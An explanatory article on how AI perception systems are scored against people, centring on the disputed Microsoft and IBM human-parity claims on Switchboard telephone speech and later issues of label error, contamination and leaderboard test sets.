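# Human-parity claims and benchmark saturation in AI perception tasks

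## How machines are scored against people on perception tests

A human-parity claim is an announcement that a machine does a task as well as people do. Since 2015, companies and research groups have made such claims about recognising speech, naming the objects in photographs, matching faces and reading medical images. Most rest on a test in which the machine made no more errors than a group of people did on the same items. The strength of that evidence depends on the items, the scoring rule and who the people were.

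In a perception task, the input is a sound or an image, and the answer is something a person could give after listening or looking. In speech recognition, the answer is a string of words. In object recognition and much of medical imaging, it is a label from a fixed list. Face recognition usually means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers now also ask language models open questions about pictures. One item in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, is to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

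### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation items, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add the condition that a research community has adopted the data and metric as its shared standard for comparison.

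*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the method now used to rank AI systems to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of the US defence research agency DARPA promoted it. Competitors trained on the same public data, and a referee scored their entries. In the strict form that *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes, the referee runs each entry on a test set that no competitor can see.

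ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in object recognition, followed this pattern in a yearly contest that began in 2010. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check what each one showed. Each photograph received one of 1,000 category names as its reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Reference labels usually come from people, and some of them are wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that contestants received the training images with their labels and the test images without, and sent their guesses to an evaluation server. The organisers withheld the test labels because a system can memorise its training items, so only its score on other items indicates how it would do on a new photograph.

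### Word error rate

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate (WER). They line up the system's output with a reference transcript and find the smallest number of edits that separates the two. Each edit is a substituted word (S), a deleted word (D) or an inserted word (I). With N words in the reference transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take the reference "i was going to see him on tuesday night again" and the output "i is going see them on a tuesday night again". They align like this:

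| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | i | was | going | to | see | him | on | – | tuesday | night | again |
| Output | i | is | going | – | see | them | on | a | tuesday | night | again |
| Edit | | S | | D | | S | | I | | | |

Two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion over ten reference words give an error rate of (2 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 40%. Real systems make similar errors. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) tallied the errors of IBM's recogniser on calls between friends and relatives in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. The recogniser's two most common confusions were "was" with "is" and "him" with "them". Its most common insertion was "a", and it dropped "to" twenty times.

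This rule weights every edit equally. Writing "them" for "him" changes who the speaker was going to see, while the stray "a" changes almost nothing, yet each adds ten points in the example. WER can also exceed 100%, because a system may insert more words than it gets right. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recogniser Whisper got stuck repeating itself, and its worst result works out at a WER of 2,161%.

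Word error rate (WER) also depends on how researchers clean up the text before counting errors. De Oliveira and colleagues stripped punctuation, expanded "gonna" and "wanna" and spelled out numbers. When they left the punctuation in, two recognisers that never output punctuation lost about ten points of accuracy, even though the words they produced were the same. A WER from one laboratory is therefore hard to compare with a human WER from another unless both used the same clean-up.

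### Top-1 and top-5 error

The simplest measure of object recognition is top-1 error, the share of images for which the system's first guess differs from the reference label. Labeling every object in a dataset as large as ImageNet was too expensive, so each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. If a system's guesses, in order of confidence, are apple, strawberry, fig, lemon and bowl, its answer is wrong by top-1 error, even though the photograph does contain an apple. The same answer is right by top-5 error, which is the share of images whose reference label is not among the system's five guesses.

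Top-5 scoring also produces odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earns full marks on a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Five sensible guesses about a dog sitting in a street can count as an error if they include two other kinds of schnauzer but not the right one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) suggests, based on its experiments, that top-5 accuracy may overstate performance and hide mistakes even on images of a single object.

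The choice of error measure matters little for ranking machines. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contestants ranked in the same order by top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure that gives a smaller penalty for confusing similar categories. A comparison with people is more sensitive to that choice because it depends on the scores themselves, not their order. It is also strange to ask a person for five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories.

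### Who the people are

A human baseline is the score a stated group of people obtained on the benchmark under stated conditions. The phrase "human performance" does not specify the group or the conditions, and speech recognition alone has examples of most of the possible groups and conditions.

The cheapest human baseline comes from crowd workers. For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to transcribe clips of about five seconds. Two workers transcribed each clip, taking an average of 27 seconds each, and the researchers kept the better transcript. For Mandarin, they used one transcriber on one sample and a group of five people working together on another.

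Trained professionals are a different population from crowd workers, and it matters whether they know they are being tested. For Microsoft's parity claim, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) included the test recordings in a transcription vendor's ordinary weekly work. Saon and colleagues instead commissioned three transcribers with good records, gave them the transcription guidelines, had a fourth, more senior transcriber check their work, and took the best result as the human figure. De Oliveira and colleagues recruited 20 listeners of diverse backgrounds, who were neither crowd workers nor professionals, and averaged their scores.

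| People | Recordings | Human error | Machine error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two crowd workers, clip by clip | English audiobooks, clean | 5.83% | 5.33% | *Deep Speech 2* |
| One transcriber | 250 Mandarin utterances | 9.7% | 5.7% | *Deep Speech 2* |
| Five people jointly | 100 Mandarin utterances | 4.0% | 3.7% | *Deep Speech 2* |
| Professionals at their usual work | Switchboard calls between strangers | 5.9% | 5.8% | Xiong and colleagues |
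| Best of three picked professionals, after a check | The same Switchboard calls | 5.1% | 5.5% | Saon and colleagues |
| Average of 20 listeners | English sentences in noise | 14.4% | 5.0% | de Oliveira and colleagues |

Most rows in the table use different recordings, so their human scores can't be compared with each other. The two Switchboard rows use the same recordings. On these, whether a machine has reached human performance depends on which people it is compared with. A machine with an error rate of 5.5% beats the professionals doing their usual work. The three selected transcribers had error rates of 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2% after their transcripts were checked, so the machine would beat one of them and lose to the other two.

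The human error rate also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Choosing the better of two transcripts for each clip requires the reference transcript, and can give a lower error rate than either worker achieved alone. Baidu's machine was four points ahead of one Mandarin transcriber but only 0.3 points ahead of the five people together. The samples differed, however, and a 0.3-point lead on 100 short utterances is weak evidence. It is also unclear how low the human error rate could go. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a Microsoft paper, notes that one could add more transcribers or let them discuss their disagreements.

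### Parity, superhuman scores, saturation and the ceiling

Parity is a machine score equal to the human baseline on the same benchmark, within a stated margin. The margin must be stated because the gaps are often tiny. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words. A superhuman score is better than the human baseline on the same benchmark. Both terms are specific to one benchmark and one group of people, and a model can succeed on one test and fail on another. Long after the first superhuman scores in object recognition, *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) assembled 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people and on which models show consistent weaknesses.

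A benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer reliably distinguish the best systems, regardless of how well people do on it. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is saturated. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which leaves only about 13 errors on its 10,000 test images for better methods to correct.

AI systems often match the human baseline on a benchmark before the benchmark is saturated. On ImageNet the human baseline was a top-5 error of 5.1%, and the system in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) beat it with 4.94%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the contest's winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. The benchmark therefore still separated better systems from worse ones for two years after parity, and the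 winning error fell to less than half the human figure. Partly for this reason, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human baselines out of its formal measure of saturation.

A benchmark can also stop separating the best systems before any of them reaches human parity. Imagine a test of 200 questions on which people score 95% and the five best systems score between 60% and 62%, a spread of four questions. If we treat the scores as independent samples, luck in the choice of questions could easily shift the gap between two such systems by nine points either way, so the leaderboard cannot rank them. Yet all five are more than 30 points short of parity. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for cases where the top scores are also close to the best that the benchmark seems to permit. Both cases count as saturation in the wider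 sense, which requires only that the scores no longer separate the systems. The distinction is still useful because a new kind of system may spread out the scores on a stagnant benchmark again.

A benchmark's ceiling is the best score that its wrong or ambiguous labels allow. If three labels in every hundred are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer scores 97%, and it could score higher only by reproducing the errors. The same limit applies to people, but machines train on thousands of labels made in the same way as the test labels and can learn the labellers' habits along with the task. Part of a superhuman score may therefore come from learning conventions that the people in the baseline were never taught.

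### Label error, distribution shift and contamination

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a benchmark score fairly estimates performance on new items if the test items are independent of the system, come from the same source as the new items, and are numerous enough. Even then, the score estimates how well the system's answers match the labels, so it measures correctness only to the extent that the labels are correct.

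A label error is a reference label that describes its item wrongly. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed crowd workers the images that a network had supposedly misclassified, along with the network's five guesses for each. By the workers' judgement, the network's top-5 error fell from 6.44% to 1.94%. People may accept a suggested answer too readily, so 1.94% is probably too low.

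Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Even a slight shift can lower scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019 by imitating the original procedure. Systems did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their rank order stayed the same.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) compared LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook benchmark, with a public collection of text used to train language models. The collection contained the sentences from 6,873 of the benchmark's 11,126 evaluation recordings. They also built speech recognisers on language models trained with and without such leaked text. The error rates differed only slightly,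 but the contaminated versions assigned clearly higher probabilities to the sentences they had been trained on.

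## Telephone speech: the parity claim on Switchboard

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software recognised the words in a conversation as well as a person does, based on a test on recorded telephone calls. Five months later IBM published its own measurement of how well people transcribe the same calls, and rejected the claim. Researchers went on revising the machine scores, the human scores and eventually the reference transcripts until 2022, which makes this the most closely examined parity claim in speech recognition.

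### The recordings and the old human figure

The US standards institute NIST used the recordings for an evaluation in 2000. The test has two halves, each with 20 conversations and about 21,500 words. In the Switchboard half, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic such as sports or politics. In the CallHome half, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. CallHome is harder for both people and machines because the speech is more casual and a second person sometimes joins on the same end of the line.

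Machines transcribed telephone conversations badly for a long time. A 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*, quotes a 1995 paper in which the researchers were pleased to have cut the word error rate (WER) on Switchboard calls from about 70% to about 50%. In a comment on the post, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum recalled thinking in the 1980s that the problem would take forty or fifty years to solve. The WER stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s, and then neural networks brought it well below 10%.

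For years researchers had cited a human error rate of 4%, a number from a 1997 survey by R. P. Lippmann. Lippmann attributed it to a "personal communication", and Xiong and colleagues could find no data behind it. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, had better evidence from a similar 2003 test set. Its transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully, and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. Those figures measure disagreement on other calls, so they give only a rough idea of the human error rate on the 2000 test.

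### Microsoft's measurement

Microsoft had slipped the NIST calls into the dozens of hours of speech that a commercial vendor transcribed for it every week. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second person listened again and corrected the result. Xiong and colleagues wanted to know the error rate of professionals "going about their normal everyday business".

The transcribers heard the same short audio segments as the machine, each from one side of a conversation. This made the task easier because the two speakers never overlapped, but harder because the transcribers couldn't hear what the other person had just said. The researchers then adjusted the spelling and formatting of the human transcripts to match the reference. Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo, two members of the team, admit in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that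 they did this partly by trial and error, which amounted to "cheating" in the transcribers' favour. The team scored the human and machine transcripts with NIST's software.

The professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the first version of the paper, the system's error rates were 5.9% and 11.1%. Over more than 21,000 words of Switchboard, it made about a dozen fewer errors than the professionals. An improved version of the system reached 5.8% and 11.0%, the figures researchers usually cite.

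The machine system combined the outputs of several recognisers by voting on each word. Individually, the recognisers had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard and between 12.2% and 17.0% on CallHome, so none of them matched the professionals. Combining recognisers is legitimate, but the human transcripts came from one typist and one corrector, with no vote among several typists.

### IBM's measurement

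Saon and colleagues at IBM found Microsoft's 5.9% estimate of human error suspiciously high next to the old figure of 4%, and asked the transcription company Appen to measure it again. Three selected Appen transcribers, all native speakers of US English, worked independently. They listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, or roughly 45 to 50 hours per person in total. A senior transcriber then checked their work, listening once or twice more.

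| Error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, typist and corrector | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's first transcriber, before and after the check | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's second transcriber | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's third transcriber | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM took the second transcriber's checked result, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human figure. Both numbers surprised the researchers, who had expected something near 4% on Switchboard and near Microsoft's 11.3% on CallHome. IBM's system did better than Microsoft's on both halves of the test, and better than Microsoft's professional transcribers. Saon and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they did not believe anyone had reached parity, which they considered attainable on Switchboard and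 "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Of IBM's two objections, the CallHome result is much stronger. On Switchboard, the machine's error rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than the best transcriber's and lower than the weakest's. On CallHome, it was 3.5 points higher than the best transcriber's, and even the weakest transcriber's unchecked work had clearly fewer errors than the machine's.

### Why the two human figures differ

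Stolcke and Droppo list several differences between the two experiments. IBM's vendor knew about the test and selected and prepared transcribers for it. Between them, the four transcribers listened to the recordings 12 to 18 times. IBM then reported only the result of the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test data.

IBM's published figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of checking the transcripts and picking the best transcriber. Before the check, the three transcribers' error rates averaged 5.7% on Switchboard and 7.9% on CallHome. The senior transcriber's corrections lowered those averages by 0.4 and 0.5 points, to 5.3% and 7.4%. Picking the best of the three lowered the human figure by another 0.2 points on Switchboard and 0.6 on CallHome. The same person came first on both, before and after the check, so the lead was probably more than luck.

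On Switchboard, this explains nearly all of the gap between the two companies' figures. On CallHome, it leaves 3.4 points unexplained, even though a second listener had corrected Microsoft's transcripts and the other company's were still uncorrected.

Context is a likely reason. IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, as Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team, while Microsoft's heard isolated segments. Relatives on the phone mumble and talk about people and events unfamiliar to an outsider. A transcriber who follows the call from the start may get used to both. Even with this context, IBM's best transcriber wrote "benji" ten times where the reference has "bentsy".

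Effort is the other possible explanation, and the kinds of error suggest it. Saon and colleagues trace the CallHome difference mainly to omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber dropped them 20 and 18 times. A professional who types for clients dozens of hours a week may well skip a half-audible "and", and few clients would complain. But no one has varied context and effort separately on these calls, so how much each contributed is unknown.

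Microsoft measured the accuracy a customer gets from an ordinary transcription service, while IBM came closer to measuring the accuracy a careful person can achieve, so neither figure is the correct one.

### The second announcement and the change of title

In August 2017 Microsoft announced that an improved system had reached 5.1% on Switchboard. The company accepted IBM's 5.1% as the human figure and said its new system had matched it. The announcement gave no figure for CallHome. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports 9.8%, which is three percentage points above IBM's human figure and worse than the result of any of IBM's three transcribers before the check.

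The Switchboard match was also narrow. The combined system had an error rate of 5.2% before the final processing step, when a simple language model rescored the candidate transcripts and lowered the rate to 5.1%. That step did not improve the CallHome result.

The second comparison was fairer than the first in one respect. The 2016 system transcribed each utterance separately, as the vendor's transcribers did. The 2017 system also used a language model that took in the conversation so far, including who had been speaking, so it had some of the context that IBM's transcribers had. The claim in the paper is more modest than the one in the announcement. Xiong and colleagues write only that the error rates are now below those Microsoft had itself measured for people, and conclude that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended".

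The original paper also changed before it appeared in a journal. The 2016 report was titled *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, while the version by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues in the *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing* is titled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Its abstract has the familiar error rates, 5.8% against 5.9% and 11.0% against 11.3%, but "the human error rate" has become "a human error rate", with the explanation that it applies to commercial bulk transcription. The abstract no longer includes the statement that the system "has reached human parity", and it ends with the suggestion that such systems "are approximating human parity" if they have enough training data of the right kind.

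The condition about training data matters because of CallHome. Both companies trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, nearly all between strangers. IBM's training set included 15 hours of CallHome speech, and Microsoft added 25 hours in 2017. Both systems therefore had far more training data resembling the Switchboard half of the test than the CallHome half.

### Speakers who appear in the training data

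IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half appear in the standard training data, some of them in as many as eight other conversations. The test calls themselves are not in the training data, so this is a milder problem than contamination by leaked test items, but a recogniser trained on someone's voice has an advantage it would lack with a new caller. Saon and colleagues thought their system's average error rate of about 8% over several test sets was more realistic than its 5.5% on Switchboard.

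Stolcke and Droppo answered by looking at the four speakers who are not in the training data. Microsoft's system did worse on them, with an average error of 7.5% against 5.9% for the other 36. But the human transcribers, who had not practised on any of the speakers, also did worse on those four, at 7.7% against 6.0%. The four simply seem to be harder to understand.

This is a good reply, but it rests on only four unseen speakers, and error rates vary a lot from speaker to speaker. A rough calculation from the spread that Stolcke and Droppo report suggests that, with so few speakers, chance could hide an advantage for the machine of two points or more, much larger than the few tenths of a point that Microsoft and IBM were arguing about.

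*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) gives human error rates of 6.0%, 4.5% and 4.7% on three other sets of calls, which NIST used in 2002, 2003 and 2004. The average is 5.1%, the same as the human figure on Switchboard, so people seem to find these calls no harder. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of around 8% on each of them, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard, so something about the Switchboard half evidently made it easier for the system.

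The systems may have done better on this test set because its voices were familiar, as IBM believed. It may also be because researchers had been developing their systems against this set for well over a decade, while the later sets went unused for most of that time. Within a day of Microsoft's announcement, a reader of the Language Log post raised the worry that if a team tries enough designs on a fixed test, one will do well partly by accident. Either way, the 5.5% and 5.1% error rates overstate how well these systems would have handled new callers.

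### The kinds of error

An error rate does not show which words a transcriber got wrong, so Stolcke and Droppo compared the machine's transcripts with the professionals' in detail. They did this partly because Microsoft wanted to use speech recognition in products such as live translation on Skype, where unfamiliar kinds of errors might cause problems at later stages.

Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe were mostly hard for the machine too. The correlation between human and machine error rates, speaker by speaker, was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The machine had unusually high error rates on two CallHome speakers, 37.5% and 64.7%. Both had briefly joined in on someone else's end of the line, and the machine was built to handle only one speaker there. Without those two, the CallHome correlation rises to 0.80.

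The most common errors were also similar. Both the machine and the professionals made errors on short words such as "a", "and", "is" and "it", which speakers tend to pronounce indistinctly. The clear exception was "uh" and "uh-huh". On Switchboard, the machine wrote "uh-huh" or something similar 29 times where the speaker had said "uh" or "um", and the professionals did so four times. On CallHome, the counts were 45 and five. The words sound similar, but "uh" tells the other person to wait and "uh-huh" tells them to go on. People rarely confuse the two, presumably because doing so would disrupt conversation. The effect on the error rate was only about 0.2 points. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the machine had learned the confusion from hastily made training transcripts that treat these sounds inconsistently.

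To test whether people could tell human transcripts from machine ones, Stolcke and Droppo set up a game at a speech-processing conference in New Orleans in 2017. Players saw the reference for one utterance next to the human and machine transcripts, both with their errors highlighted, and had to pick out the human one. They chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. That is not significantly better than guessing, but it does not prove that no difference exists. Technical difficulties prevented players from hearing the recordings, but most of them knew the field, and the researchers had told them about the "uh-huh" giveaway.

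A player who sees one utterance at a time has little chance of noticing a tendency that only shows up over thousands of words, and there was one. Microsoft's first paper already broke the errors down by type:

| Share of reference words | Machine, Switchboard | People, Switchboard | Machine, CallHome | People, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Deleted | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
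| Inserted | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All errors | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 11.3% |

The professionals and the machine had almost equal total error rates, but they made different kinds of errors. The professionals tended to leave out words they were unsure of, while the machine tended to write something else. The difference is large on CallHome. Counting only wrong words in the transcript and ignoring omissions, the error rate was 4.8% for the professionals and 7.9% for the machine.

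In 2021 Mansfield, Ng and colleagues analysed the same Microsoft transcripts in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*. They confirmed the pattern with statistical tests and compared errors by word class. On CallHome the machine was 80% more likely than the professionals to get a content word wrong (a noun, verb or other word that carries much of the meaning), and three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. A typical error was "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise". The professionals' weakness was conversational words such as "um" and "uh-huh". They missed 8% of these on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome.

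For someone who wants to read what was said, a missing "uh-huh" hardly matters, while a wrong noun may matter a good deal. By that standard, the professionals' CallHome transcripts were better than the machine's, and parity came from a scoring rule that counts both errors equally. Mansfield and colleagues point out that a computer may also use a transcript to hold a conversation. Listeners rely on "um" and "uh-huh" to manage a conversation even if they couldn't write them down afterwards, but a computer working from a transcript has only the cues it contains. A machine may therefore need to transcribe better than a person to converse as well as one.

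The same researchers tried to reproduce Microsoft's error rates but could not, because Microsoft had not described its text clean-up in enough detail. With their own clean-up, the error rate on Switchboard was 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for the professionals. On CallHome the rates were 12.9% and 14.0%. The machine's lead remained small on Switchboard and grew on CallHome, but all four error rates differed from Microsoft's by a point or more, which is larger than the margin behind the 2016 claim. One probable cause of the difference is that the researchers counted a contraction such as "I'm" as one word instead of two.

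### From 5.0% to 2.3%

Machine scores on Switchboard kept improving in small steps. In 2020 two offline systems reached 4.9% and 4.8%, and Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel reported 5.0% for a system that transcribes while the speaker is still talking, in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*. They called this superhuman because it beat 5.5%, the average of Microsoft's and IBM's human figures. Their abstract gives the delay as one second, but in their detailed results the system needed about 1.8 seconds to reach 5.0% and matched the 5.5% at one second.

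Averaging the results of two experiments with different people and procedures gives an odd baseline, since no group of people scored 5.5%. The paper also uses this baseline only for Switchboard. On CallHome, its system had an error rate of 10.1%, while the same averaging would give a human error rate of about 9%.

IBM went further in 2021 with a system, described by Tüske and colleagues, that had error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The CallHome result equalled the error rate of IBM's best transcriber, four years after the company had called parity on CallHome a distant dream. This is better evidence of parity than anything from 2016 or 2017, because the system matched a more demanding human figure on the harder set of calls.

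The researchers attributed the superhuman score on Switchboard to the speakers in the training data and to having tuned the system's settings on the test calls. They added that IBM might have overestimated human error. The tuning also affected CallHome, which belongs to the same test. The machine's error rate was slightly higher than the human rate on the 2002 set (6.3% against 6.0%) and the 2004 set (5.2% against 4.7%). The gap was wider on the 2003 set, where the machine's error rate was 7.2% on one part and 5.9% on the other, against 4.5% for people.

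By this point the reference transcripts had become a problem. In 2016 a Language Log reader had asked who created the perfect transcript against which professionals make 5.9% errors. Other people created it, and they make mistakes too. Another post on the blog, *You can help improve ASR*, explains why this matters more as machines improve. Nearly every difference between a bad system's output and the reference is the system's fault, but with a good system, many of the differences are points on which two competent listeners would disagree.

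*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected the reference. The researchers, who worked at the speech-recognition company Mod9, hired a linguist to go through the Switchboard half. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but none from machines, which if anything would bias the corrections in favour of people. Most of the changes rejoined contractions. A script had split every contraction into two words, so the scoring software often counted one mistake twice. NIST's rules already let a system leave out "uh" without penalty, and the researchers extended this to "uh-huh".

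With the original files, IBM's 2021 system scored 4.6% in their hands. NIST's later rules for equivalent spellings brought that to 4.4%, the corrected transcripts to 2.7% and the remaining changes to 2.3%. Half of the system's apparent errors had come from the reference and the scoring. They then scored commercial recognisers and human services in the same way:

| Transcriber | WER | Share of its words that are correct | Share of spoken words it got |
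|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's research system | 2.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| TranscribeMe (people), verbatim service | 4.3% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Microsoft's commercial recogniser | 4.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Rev (people) | 4.8% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Amazon's commercial recogniser | 5.0% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| cielo24 (people) | 11.7% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| TranscribeMe (people), first draft | 13.0% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

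Unlike the other systems in the table, IBM's received the reference segmentation, which marks where each utterance begins and ends, so it did not have to find the speech in a five-minute recording. The human services got the full recordings, with both sides of the call. Faria and colleagues scored commercial recognisers with and without the segmentation and found that it lowered their error rates by anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3 points. If IBM's error rate had been 1.3 points higher without it, the rate would have been about 3.6%, still lower than that of the best human service. The system's lead over these services therefore probably doesn't depend on the segmentation, though the familiar speakers and the tuning on the test calls may account for some of the lead.

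The habit of leaving words out was extreme in the two human services at the bottom of the table, which missed more than a tenth of the spoken words. The words they did write were as accurate as those of the more careful services. Their transcripts did not label the speakers, which also made them harder to score fairly. Judged only on the words written, all four human services were more accurate than any of the commercial recognisers, and only IBM's research system was more accurate than the people. Microsoft's recogniser had a lower WER than Rev because it left out fewer words. It cost about three cents a minute, against $1.25 for Rev.

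Faria and colleagues did not rescore the human transcripts from 2016 and 2017, so we cannot tell whether the faulty reference had favoured the humans or the machines in the original dispute. Correcting the reference moved one machine's score by 1.7 points, more than the 0.1-point lead on which Microsoft had claimed parity or the 0.4-point deficit on which IBM had denied it.

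## Speech recognition on accents, noise and hidden test sets

Switchboard tested only American telephone conversation. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a popular way to compare recognisers today, covers several kinds of speech. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has run this public ranking since September 2023. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the best systems had an average WER of about 4.4% on 25 November 2026. The top system's error rate was about 2% on read speech and between 5% and 12% on spontaneous speech. The leaderboard ranks only machines, so none of these figures can establish parity with humans.

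### How the leaderboard computes its average

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight English test sets of short clips, mostly up to 30 seconds long. Two consist of audiobooks and two of financial calls and meetings. The rest are office meetings, TED talks, speeches in the European Parliament, and a mixture of podcasts, YouTube videos and audiobooks. The leaderboard averages the WERs for the eight sets without weighting them by size. Three hours of TED talks therefore count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings, and the two audiobook sets, where machines do best, carry a quarter of the weight.

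Before scoring, a text normaliser cleans up both the system's output and the reference transcript. It removes punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "uh" and "um", writes numbers as digits and standardises spelling. Removing fillers is fair to systems that leave them out by design, but fillers are among the words that professional transcribers most often missed on Switchboard, so a leaderboard score can't be compared with the human figures from that test.

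The leading systems have very similar error rates. On 27 March 2026 the leaderboard had 86 systems from 26 organisations. Cohere's Transcribe came first with 5.42%, followed by systems from Zoom with 5.47% and IBM with 5.52%, and the tenth system had 6.05%. First and third place differed by one word in a thousand, and first and tenth by about six. Text clean-up can change error rates by more than that. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, added some clean-up rules for their own recordings to the leaderboard's rules, and every system's error rate fell by about 0.8 to 1.1 points. The systems improved about equally, so such rules change their scores but hardly affect their order.

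The ranking of systems depends on the length of the recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 ranked seventh on short clips but first on recordings longer than 30 seconds, with an error rate of 7.3%. Cohere's system had an error rate of 9.7% on the longer recordings, behind four commercial services.

Scores from different months may not be comparable either. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.39% for Cohere's new model in December and 6.26% for its March model, which had scored 5.42% at the time. The most likely explanation is that the maintainers had added harder test sets in between. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a separate index with its own mix of recordings. The Chinese company StepFun took first place on that index in September with a WER of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the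 top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

### Private test sets

Anyone can download the leaderboard's eight public sets, including people who are choosing training data. Srivastav and colleagues concede that they can't rule out contamination, though a suspiciously high score on one of the sets might indicate that a system had trained on it.

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (August 2026), Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warned that public scores increasingly suggest human-level performance but may partly reflect patterns learned from the tests. Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, describes the three probes they used on 11 open models. They checked whether a model would reproduce errors in the reference transcripts, fill in numbers they had silenced in the audio, and switch between spellings that sound the same. Several leading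 models reproduced the reference text even where it conflicted with the audio, particularly on familiar benchmark recordings. The effect often weakened on newly collected or synthetic speech, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmarks.

Hugging Face had already added private test sets in May, as its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains. ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for raising a benchmark score without improving the system's general ability.) The 11 sets contain about 30 hours of speech. Seven come from Appen, whose transcribers IBM had used to measure human error on Switchboard, and four from another data company, DataoceanAI. They include scripted speech in American, British, Indian, Australian and Canadian accents, but conversation only in the first three.

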